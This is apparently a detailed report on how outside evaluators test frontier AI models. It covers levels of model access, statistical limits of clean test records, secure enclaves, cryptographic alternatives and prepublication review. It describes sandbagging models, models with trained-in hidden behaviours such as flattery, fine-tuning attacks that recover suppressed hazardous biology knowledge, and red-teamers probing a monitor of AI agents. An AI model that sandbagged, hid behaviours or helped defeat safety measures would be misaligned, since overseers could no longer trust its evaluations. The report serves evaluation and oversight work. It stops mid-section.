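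Legislators could adapt it for AI models, but they would have to change more than the definition of data. A platform hands over records that already exist, while the biology team would be creating new and possibly dangerous text, so a duty to publish everything would be unwise. The regulator could instead require the team to publish its methods and success rates, and to give the dangerous answers only to the company and the authorities.

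### Which route should the biology team take?

| Route | Version of the model | May the team try to defeat the safeguards? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Public | Not without permission | The company may close the account |
| Company research programme | Public | Not without permission | The same, after a wait for credit |
| Exemption at Anthropic | Public, unless agreed otherwise | Yes, if Anthropic approves | The team needs a collaborator inside the company |
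| Bug bounty | Chosen by the company | Yes, within the bounty's rules | It rewards single weaknesses and may restrict publication |
| Evaluator under the EU Code | Public, and the one with fewest safeguards | Yes, within the Code's conditions | The company selects the evaluators |
| Expert for the European Commission | Whatever the Commission obtains | Yes, if the evaluation calls for it | The Commission decides when and what to test |
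| Auditor under a state law | Set by the audit contract | Set by the audit contract | The company hires the auditor |
| Digital Services Act | None | No | The law covers platform data |

The team should first apply to become an evaluator under the Code, if the model's developer has signed it. This is the only route open to applicants that offers both a version of the model with few safeguards and a promise of no retaliation. The team could then compare that version with the public one. If the public model answered 2% of the questions and the other answered 70%, the team would know that the safeguards were blocking most of the answers and that the model would be dangerous without them.

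If the company turns the team down, the next best choice is to use the public API with written permission. The request should state how many questions the team will ask, who will see the answers and what the team intends to publish. It should also name the account so that the company's enforcement staff can recognise the traffic. The team can apply for research credit at the same time, but it shouldn't treat an award as permission to test dangerous questions.

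Without permission, the team could still ask the model harmless questions that need similar skills, such as how to fix a failed experiment with a safe laboratory strain of bacteria. The answers would show whether the model can give useful practical advice, but not whether its safeguards would block questions about a dangerous strain. The team could also run all 300 original questions on a model whose weights are public, but the results would apply only to that model.

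## How much access does a sound evaluation need?

Showing that a model is dangerous may require very little access, because one confirmed dangerous answer can be enough. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model can fail a question because it lacks the knowledge, because it has learned to refuse, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it is deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell these cases apart.

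Suppose a developer accepts the biology team from the last section as an external evaluator and lets it test a new model before release. The team still has its 300 questions and wants to know whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. How much it can conclude depends on what it can see and change in the model, what the developer tells it, and how long it has to run tests.

### What each level of access adds

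The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how a company built and deployed its model.

With black-box access, the team sends the model questions and reads its answers. The developer can make this access more useful by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and by letting the team switch off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen questions and answers. It can also show the team the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the reasoning contains the right way to rescue a failed experiment but the answer leaves it out, the team knows that a low score on that question doesn't reflect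 ignorance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing faithfully reflects how a system would behave in practice and works whatever the model's internal design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of what the model computes before it answers. For example, log-probabilities might show that the model gave a wrong option a 45% chance and the right one 40%. An evaluator who saw only the answer would record a failure and miss that the model had nearly chosen correctly.

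Charnock and colleagues also place fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data at this level. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The team could fine-tune the model on a few dozen worked answers about harmless bacteria, then ask the original questions again. If the score rose sharply, the model probably had the knowledge already, because so few examples about harmless bacteria can't have taught it much about dangerous ones.

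With white-box access, the team can inspect the whole model, including its activations, the values it computes while working on an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt or the model would alter the answer. Gradients let the team calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat a safeguard, whereas a black-box tester must search by trial and error. The team can also build a probe, a simple detector for patterns in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when a model is deceiving the user.

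Outside-the-box material helps the team interpret these results. If the company removed virology papers from the training data, a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge. If it left the papers in and trained the model to refuse, the team has good reason to keep trying. Logs of the company's own tests might contain a correct answer to a question the team had marked as a failure. Evaluators have usually received much less. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

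Researchers don't agree on where one level of access ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box, along with helpful-only models. Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" should therefore list exactly what the company provided.

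### What can a clean record prove?

A team with shallow access may first try to compensate by asking more questions. Simple probability shows how much this can help.

Let *p* be the true rate at which the model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

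*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous answers is still about 26%. The bound falls to 3% after 100 such runs and to 0.3% after 1,000.

Even a rate of 0.3% may be too high, because someone who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A criminal who needs only one could be patient enough to try.

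The team's 3,000 runs may also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would, because the team asks each of its 300 questions ten times. If the wording of a question triggers a refusal, it will probably do so on all ten attempts. In the worst case, the team has the equivalent of 300 independent runs, and its upper bound is 1% rather than 0.1%.

Log-probabilities can reduce the number of runs an evaluation team needs. If a model has a one-in-5,000 chance of giving a dangerous reply, a black-box tester might need thousands of runs to see it once, while a grey-box tester may be able to read the probability directly. This works best for short answers, because long ones, such as laboratory instructions, can take many forms.

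More runs will not fix weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by finding the right prompt or giving it the right tools. The upper bound applies only to the questions as the team worded them. If the team asks plainly and an attacker has found a way to disguise the request, a million clean runs will give a very precise estimate for the plain request but won't measure how often the disguised one works.

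Testers can't try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

### Does deeper access change the findings?

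Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, received little more than black-box access. They compared auditing with so little access to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. Later experiments have tested the argument more directly and support some parts better than others.

Che and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the biology team. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with public weights. They had 65 versions to test, including copies saved during training and one model from other researchers. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

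The original model answered about 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each of eight methods scored between about a quarter and a third, close to chance. No prompt attack raised any of these versions above 40%, but attacks on the internals or weights brought seven of them back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

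The team would have reached very different conclusions with each kind of access. For the unlearning method that performed best overall, the strongest prompt attack produced a score of 28%, which suggests the knowledge was gone, but the strongest attack on the model itself produced 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and for most methods a single training step recovered much of the lost score.

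The same set of fine-tuning attacks improved the original model by only about one percentage point. This makes it more likely that the attacks recovered knowledge the other versions already had than that they taught the models biology, even though some used biology papers as training material.

These results also matter for models that customers can't fine-tune. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt attack that UK AISI had kept secret from most of the research team, and the same was true for 60 of the 65. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what people might achieve with prompts not yet invented.

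Access to a model's internals is less decisive when testers want to know whether it is sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. The testers first used the models' answers, different prompts and probes of the activations, and classified only one model correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

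Training solved part of the problem. After training on a single correct example of the task, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. But some of the models that weren't sandbagging also improved, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. This matters less to the biology team, because it wants to know what the model can do and doesn't have to prove that it was sandbagging.

There is also evidence that evaluators do not always learn more by looking inside a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers had an AI agent look for hidden behaviours that they had trained into other models, such as flattering the user. The most effective tools were black-box ones, which helped the agent question the models from outside. White-box tools, which look inside a model, raised the agent's average success rate from about 40% to 47% on one group of models and made little difference on another.

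Part of the explanation may be that the test models revealed their hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* found that its models rarely confessed after being trained not to, but that some of the hidden behaviours still appeared in ordinary answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models with a planted bias. Black-box audits were more successful on models that stated their bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools might do much worse against a model that hid its bias well.

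White-box access lets evaluators both change a model and read its internals. They have reliably recovered suppressed knowledge by changing a model and retesting it, but their attempts to read internals have had mixed results. The biology team should therefore value permission to fine-tune the model more than access to every activation.

### Do the results apply to closed models?

Most of this research used open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them. Che and colleagues used only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Taylor and colleagues built their sandbagging models from one larger Llama model. A frontier developer's model will be much more capable, and the developer may have suppressed its knowledge in a different way. The biology team therefore can't assume that fine-tuning would raise a closed model's score by 40 percentage points, as it did for a small open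 one.

Anyone can fine-tune an open model, but an attacker can fine-tune a closed model only if the company sells fine-tuning as a service or someone steals the weights. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore direct evidence of what an open model's users could do. For most closed models, it instead indicates what attackers might do if they stole the weights or found prompts that testers missed.

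Closed models can have this weakness too. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the result doesn't establish whether current closed models have the same weakness.

Better evidence would require companies to let external evaluators test white-box access on closed models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluators had yet piloted this, though OpenAI's later arrangement with Goodfire may begin to change that. Until companies allow more such tests, they can hardly use the lack of evidence from closed models to argue against deeper access.

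### Three dimensions and three levels

Deeper access to a model doesn't help evaluators much if they have no time to use what they find. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat model access, information about the model, and evaluation time as separate dimensions. They divide the information into four types: training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal evaluations, and its safety measures.

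The three dimensions affect one another. If the biology team had only five days, it would probably not finish reading a thousand pages of training records. It could partly make up for this with log-probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer runs. But one dimension can't fully replace another. If a secret phrase made the model drop its safeguards, the team would struggle to find it through questions alone, even with full details of the training data.

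Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and control of classifiers | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities and classifier responses | White-box, including activations, gradients and full control of how fine-tuning works |
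| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a summary of internal tests, and details of safety filters | Detailed testing methods and more of the deployment settings | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
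| When it might suit | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code, on the authors' reading | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. The Code refers to these three standards when it calls for "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define AL1, AL2 or AL3. They acknowledge that people may disagree about which level is appropriate in a given case, and warn that a company doesn't necessarily comply with the Code just by using best practice or the state of the art.

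On this scale, the biology team needs AL2, mainly because fine-tuning begins there. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies, and note that companies have provided parts of it before. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the classifiers work.

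A company can offer different levels of access in different dimensions. For example, METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol resembled AL1, but that doesn't show whether METR also had the 20 business days or all the information that AL1 includes. A report that gave only one overall level could easily mislead readers.

### What can go wrong in a short test?

Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both periods were too short to meet even AL1, which is supposed to represent current best practice.

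In a week, the biology team could run the questions it had already written and try some well-known ways around the safeguards. It would have little time to write new questions in response to what it found, build software that let the model use laboratory tools, or repeat a test that had gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that certification in aviation and nuclear safety, by contrast, takes months.

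Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period, can use up much of the time available for an evaluation. With a limit of 500 requests a day, the team would need six days to ask its 3,000 questions. If it then found a mistake in its scoring program, it could rescore the saved answers, but if the mistake was in the questions, it would have to start over.

Brundage and colleagues list several other problems that evaluators face in practice:

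- API faults that appear only after a test has been running for hours
- very large, slow models that take so long to answer that the connection times out
- new settings, such as a change in how long the model reasons, that arrive without warning
- updates to the model during the test, which invalidate the earlier results
- weaker or compressed versions that the provider substitutes when its servers are busy, without telling the evaluator

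The last two are particularly troublesome because the team may not notice them. If the model's score on the disguised questions fell from 40% on Tuesday to 25% on Thursday, the team might credit the safeguards when the company had switched to a weaker model. The team could guard against this by asking the same 50 harmless questions every morning and looking for sudden changes in the answers. Brundage and colleagues describe early work on automatic checks for such changes in a model's "fingerprint". A written promise from the company to keep one version available throughout the test would be even better.

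If evaluators get more time, the company's staff must support them for longer, and the company may have to delay the release. The company may also keep improving the model, so that the version the team spent four weeks testing differs from the one customers get. Giving evaluators access to both early copies and launch candidates, as OpenAI did for o3, would reduce this problem.

### What are the risks and costs of deeper access?

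The most obvious risk is that evaluators will leak something valuable, which Charnock and colleagues consider unlikely but possible. Besides the model itself, an evaluator could reveal how the company selects its training data or where its safety filters are weakest. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Anthropic gives a similar reason for withholding its models' architecture from METR.

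A helpful-only model could also be misused. It is useful to the biology team because it doesn't refuse, and it would be useful to a criminal for the same reason. A dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest team would have to guard its fine-tuning examples and notes on what worked, as well as the harmful answers, because all of these could help an attacker.

Companies can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model but can't copy it. The company could let the biology team fine-tune the model and read its activations through an API while the weights stayed on the company's computers. Even then, repeated queries could reveal some of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues recommend further precautions used in other industries, such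 as temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator did, and access only to what each person needs. Companies can also use secure hardware and other technical protections.

Giving evaluators access takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, and the people who know how to do this may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything each time.

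Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of whole audits, including reviews of how the company is run, but describe their figures as very uncertain. They put a limited audit, lasting from several weeks to a few months, at $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit with grey-box access might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily afford the cheaper audits, but most university departments would need outside funding to carry one out.

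For the biology team's question, the benefits of AL2 probably outweigh its risks. Fine-tuning through an API could reveal knowledge that prompting had not revealed, without giving the team a copy of the model. The case for full white-box access is weaker because it exposes more of the company's secrets and the tools for reading a model's internals are still unreliable. That balance would change if the tools improved, or if the team had to rule out sandbagging before the company made a risky release.

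The team should therefore ask for a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, permission to fine-tune through the API, the company's own biology test results, and at least 20 business days with a fixed version of the model. If it gets only a week of black-box access to the public version, it can still report any dangerous answers it finds, but it shouldn't report that the model lacks the knowledge to give them.

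## Can a secret test be run on a secret model?

The biology team has to test an unreleased model on its 300 questions without showing them to the developer, which could train on them by accident or on purpose. Some questions might themselves be hazardous, because they hint at what a weapons-maker needs to know. The developer won't give the team the model's weights.

An ordinary API protects the model but not the test, because the weights stay on the company's computers while the team's questions arrive there as readable text. The company can promise not to store the questions, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a promise can't rule out an accidental leak into later training data. It cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

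Running a test on a proprietary model can reveal the questions to its developer, even if nobody has published them. If Scale ran DualChem through ordinary APIs, the models' developers have already received its "held out" questions, whether or not they kept them.

One simple solution is for both sides to give their secrets, the model and the benchmark, to a third party they trust. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement, in which the third party runs the test on readable copies of both. A government institute could be the third party, but one break-in there could then expose both secrets.

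### How does a secure enclave work?

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown.

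In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the biology team and the developer would take these steps:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud provider. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The enclave sends both sides an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expected. Even a tiny change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
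3. If their programs need to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of their material, such as a fake model and some invented questions.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the program that runs the model. The team uploads its questions and its scoring program. Everything travels over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
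6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on. It then shuts down.

Step 5 is awkward because the code may be secret too. The developer's program could reveal how the model is built, for example. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include basic operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave. A separate program checks that the hidden code uses only the listed functions. The team could then be confident that the developer's code wouldn't copy the team's questions, without learning how the model works.

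### Who must the two sides still trust?

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. If its secret keys leaked, an attacker could forge an attestation. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them to check what they do. Trask and colleagues conclude that the protection holds as long as the manufacturer and the cloud provider don't collude.

Ordinary programming mistakes may be a more common danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's security review of an AI service that WhatsApp runs in enclaves. The review found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One was that the system loaded some configuration files after it had taken its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to load harmful code, and the attestation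 would still have looked correct. An enclave for AI evaluation could have the same fault, so the biology team should ask for an independent security review as well as an attestation.

The team must also trust the developer to upload the right model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights. This is only partly right. An enclave can fingerprint the weights it receives, but the fingerprint doesn't show that customers get the same model. A developer could upload a more cautious version for the test and sell another. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that its public service runs on weights with the same fingerprint.

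The developer also takes a risk, because it can't watch for misuse of a helpful-only model when the questions are hidden from it. So developers would still need to vet evaluators, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

### What can the results give away?

An enclave protects the questions and weights during the test, but the results can still reveal something about both. Suppose a developer runs a five-question test on two versions of a model, the second of which was trained without virology papers.

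| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With virology papers | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Without virology papers | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

If the developer sees the score for each question, it can guess that questions 2 and 4 are about virology. If it sees only the totals, it learns that some questions are probably about virology, but not which ones. The difference grows with the length of the test: a total for 300 questions has only 301 possible values, while a list of 300 right-or-wrong results has 2^300.

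A developer that sees only total scores can still learn about the test by repeating it often enough. Singh and colleagues, cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. A developer could do the same with an enclave without seeing any of the questions. The two sides should therefore agree in advance how many versions the developer may test, and they should report every score.

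A single total score protects both sides well but is poor evidence, because it doesn't show why the model failed a question. The biology team needs the full answers to find that out, while the developer could receive just the total. The developer couldn't then see the dangerous answers it needs to fix, so the team could show it a few of the worst answers and stop using those questions.

### What have the trials shown?

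The earliest trial, run in 2024 by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, used a public model and public data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio for UK AISI's confidential questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that manages the exchange of code, approvals and results.

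Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure and that the human steps took most of the time, but not that either organisation would trust the procedure with something valuable. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full design, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

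CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined was a plan for research, not a trial. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two would use PySyft, and the work should inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity. The announcement names no model, dataset or developer.

In June 2026, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a test with a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It ran the model in enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 chips and read the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test had no real secret to protect, but it showed that enclaves can handle a very large model and give evaluators some access to its internals.

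McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company hosted the test, report that encryption made GLM-5.1 about 7% slower when it was just answering questions, and 33% slower when the tool was reading its activations. Most of the difference arose because the tool needs to step in between instructions. Normally the main processor records a long series of instructions and sends them to the AI chip all at once. With the tool, it must send them one at a time, and each exchange with the chip has to be encrypted.

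Reading the model's activations, however, added more time than encryption did. In one set of timings, an ordinary run without encryption took 0.445 seconds. Reading the activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised it to 2.168 seconds. An evaluator reading a model's internals would therefore face a much slower run even if the developer allowed it to work without an enclave.

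### Has anyone tested a real proprietary model this way?

Google DeepMind announced the first such test on 27 August 2026. Two outside organisations, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute, separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce harmful content relevant to Singapore.

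AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used a selection from a reserve set that no model had processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff judged the answers. Trask and colleagues' 2026 paper on the pilot gives no scores, so it is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

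OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the milestone that the 2024 trial had missed, because both sides used enclaves to protect assets they really wanted to keep secret. That is a fair description. But the protection was weaker than the general procedure promises, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps:

- Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the project didn't have time to replace. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
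- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they got an identical copy, because each build requires private signing keys. Its source code is public, however, and outsiders have checked the process for building it.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google also owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users' data from the cloud provider, and here the provider was the company AVERI was hiding its prompts from. The technical paper supports the conclusion that Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to see the prompts, which is weaker than the statement in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The enclave therefore gave good protection against an accidental leak, but protection against deliberate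 cheating still depended partly on trusting Google. A later trial could reduce that dependence by using another company's cloud and an independent service to verify the attestation.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model that ran on a single H100 chip and was already on sale. The pilot's organisers call it "frontier class", but it wasn't one of the most capable models of its time. The pilot shows that a developer will put a commercial model in an enclave for outsiders to test. None of these trials did so with a flagship model or an unreleased one.

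Scaling up to the largest models will take more engineering because they need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. In 2024 they had warned that a cluster of enclaves creates new ways for information to leak, such as through the timing of messages between chips.

The human work involved in each test has also been slow to improve. Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. The 2026 paper still describes this as a long-term goal, and names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. The basic technology works, but each test still has to be arranged individually, and the developer has to be willing to spend staff time on it.

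### Could cryptography replace the trusted chip?

Two other methods rely on mathematics instead of a special chip. Secure multi-party computation splits each secret into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers. Suppose Alice's secret number is 7 and Bob's is 5, and they want a third person to learn only the sum. Alice splits 7 into 10 and −3, and Bob splits 5 into 1 and 4. One computer adds 10 and 1 to get 11, and another adds −3 and 4 to get 1. The third person adds 11 and 1 to get 12. Neither computer receives 7 or 5, so the secrets are safe unless the operators share their pieces with each other.

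In the same way, computers could run a model without any of them seeing the full weights or questions. But a language model also has to multiply secret numbers, billions of times for each token, and the computers must exchange messages to do it. A 2023 paper reported that a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a public Meta model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours, and the biology team's 3,000 answers would take almost three years if produced one after another.

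A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then runs the model on a question and supplies a proof that the answer came from weights with that fingerprint. The team can check the proof without seeing the weights, but the developer normally has to see the question to run the model, so the method doesn't keep the test secret.

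Zero-knowledge proofs could still fill a gap that enclaves leave. If a developer attached them to some of its public model's answers, the team could check that customers were getting the same model it had tested. The computation required is again a problem. In 2024, the paper "zkLLM" reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes.

| | Hides the questions from the developer? | Hides the weights from the evaluator? | Computing cost | Example |
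|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | No | Yes | None extra | Any model on sale through an API |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the chip and approved code are sound | Yes, on the same condition | About 7% more time for GLM-5.1's answers, or 33% when reading activations | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the computers' operators don't collude | Yes, on the same condition | About five minutes per token | LLaMA-7B (2023) |
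| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Up to 15 minutes per proof | A model with 13 billion parameters (2024) |

The PUMA and zkLLM figures are several years old, and newer systems may be faster or handle larger models. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought privacy-preserving tools would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale. An enclave is the more practical choice for testing a large model on thousands of questions.

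### What can a university use in the meantime?

A government can keep the test data itself, as NIST does in the AI Technology Evaluation, its July 2026 programme for testing models from volunteers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST isolates the testing environment and uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every participant.

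This makes NIST the trusted third party, which is a good way to prevent contamination. But a developer that gives NIST a copy of its model must trust NIST to protect the weights, and if NIST instead sends its images to the developer's API, the developer can see them. The programme wouldn't help the biology team yet, because none of its three tasks measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. NIST plans to add tasks over time, but even if it added a relevant one, the team would have to let NIST hold its questions.

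Shared academic computing can help with a different problem, the cost of studying a large model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for researchers. Researchers use the NNsight software library to write code that reads or changes a model's activations, then send the code to the project's computers. This lets a university study a model too large for its own machines.

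The project hosts models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't protect a developer's secrets. But the biology team could use it to develop and debug a method before asking a company for time in an enclave. The same software might be useful in the enclave. In their 2024 report, Trask and colleagues suggested NNsight as a possible way for outside researchers to propose tests without seeing a model's full design. The team would still have to adapt its method to the closed model, since a probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's.

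## Can evaluators publish freely and remain independent?

Suppose the biology team has tested the developer's unreleased model and written a paper about it. The developer will probably have asked for prepublication review, the right to read the manuscript first and request deletions or a delay. It could use that right to remove a trade secret, delay the paper while it fixes a flaw, keep dangerous details out of print, or suppress a finding that makes it look bad. A contract that requires the developer's "approval" without limiting the grounds for refusal allows all four.

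According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluation results, and they grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR has described its dealings with companies in more detail than most evaluators, so much of the evidence comes from its reports.

### Removing trade secrets

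The best reason for this kind of review is that it lets a company share more. The team might accidentally reveal the model's size by printing a table of log-probabilities. A company that couldn't check for such mistakes would probably withhold the log-probabilities, which would make the test worse. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

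Evaluators also have to protect what they learn before they publish. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them use codenames. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

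Academics object that the company decides what counts as secret, and that readers can't judge a conclusion without the evidence for it. For example, if evaluators found that a safety filter failed on long answers, the filter's settings might be both a trade secret and the best explanation of the failure.

Readers can better assess a redacted report when evaluators describe what they removed. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions or tone. Readers still have to take METR's word for that, but they know what kind of evidence is missing. Anthropic has also let METR compare redacted and unredacted drafts of one of its risk reports, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer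 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who sees both can judge whether the cuts hide anything important.

### Delaying publication

A short delay gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found new vulnerabilities. It would have been reckless to immediately publish instructions for exploiting them.

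The academic objection is strongest when a delay has no end date. A paper about a model's safeguards is most useful while people are using the model. If a company can keep asking for another month, it can delay the paper until it has replaced the model and few people have a reason to act on the findings.

Checking a draft for factual errors needn't take long. METR sent the four companies in a 2026 study a draft one week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits in response. A week was probably enough only because the companies had already approved the non-public information in the draft.

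### Withholding hazardous detail

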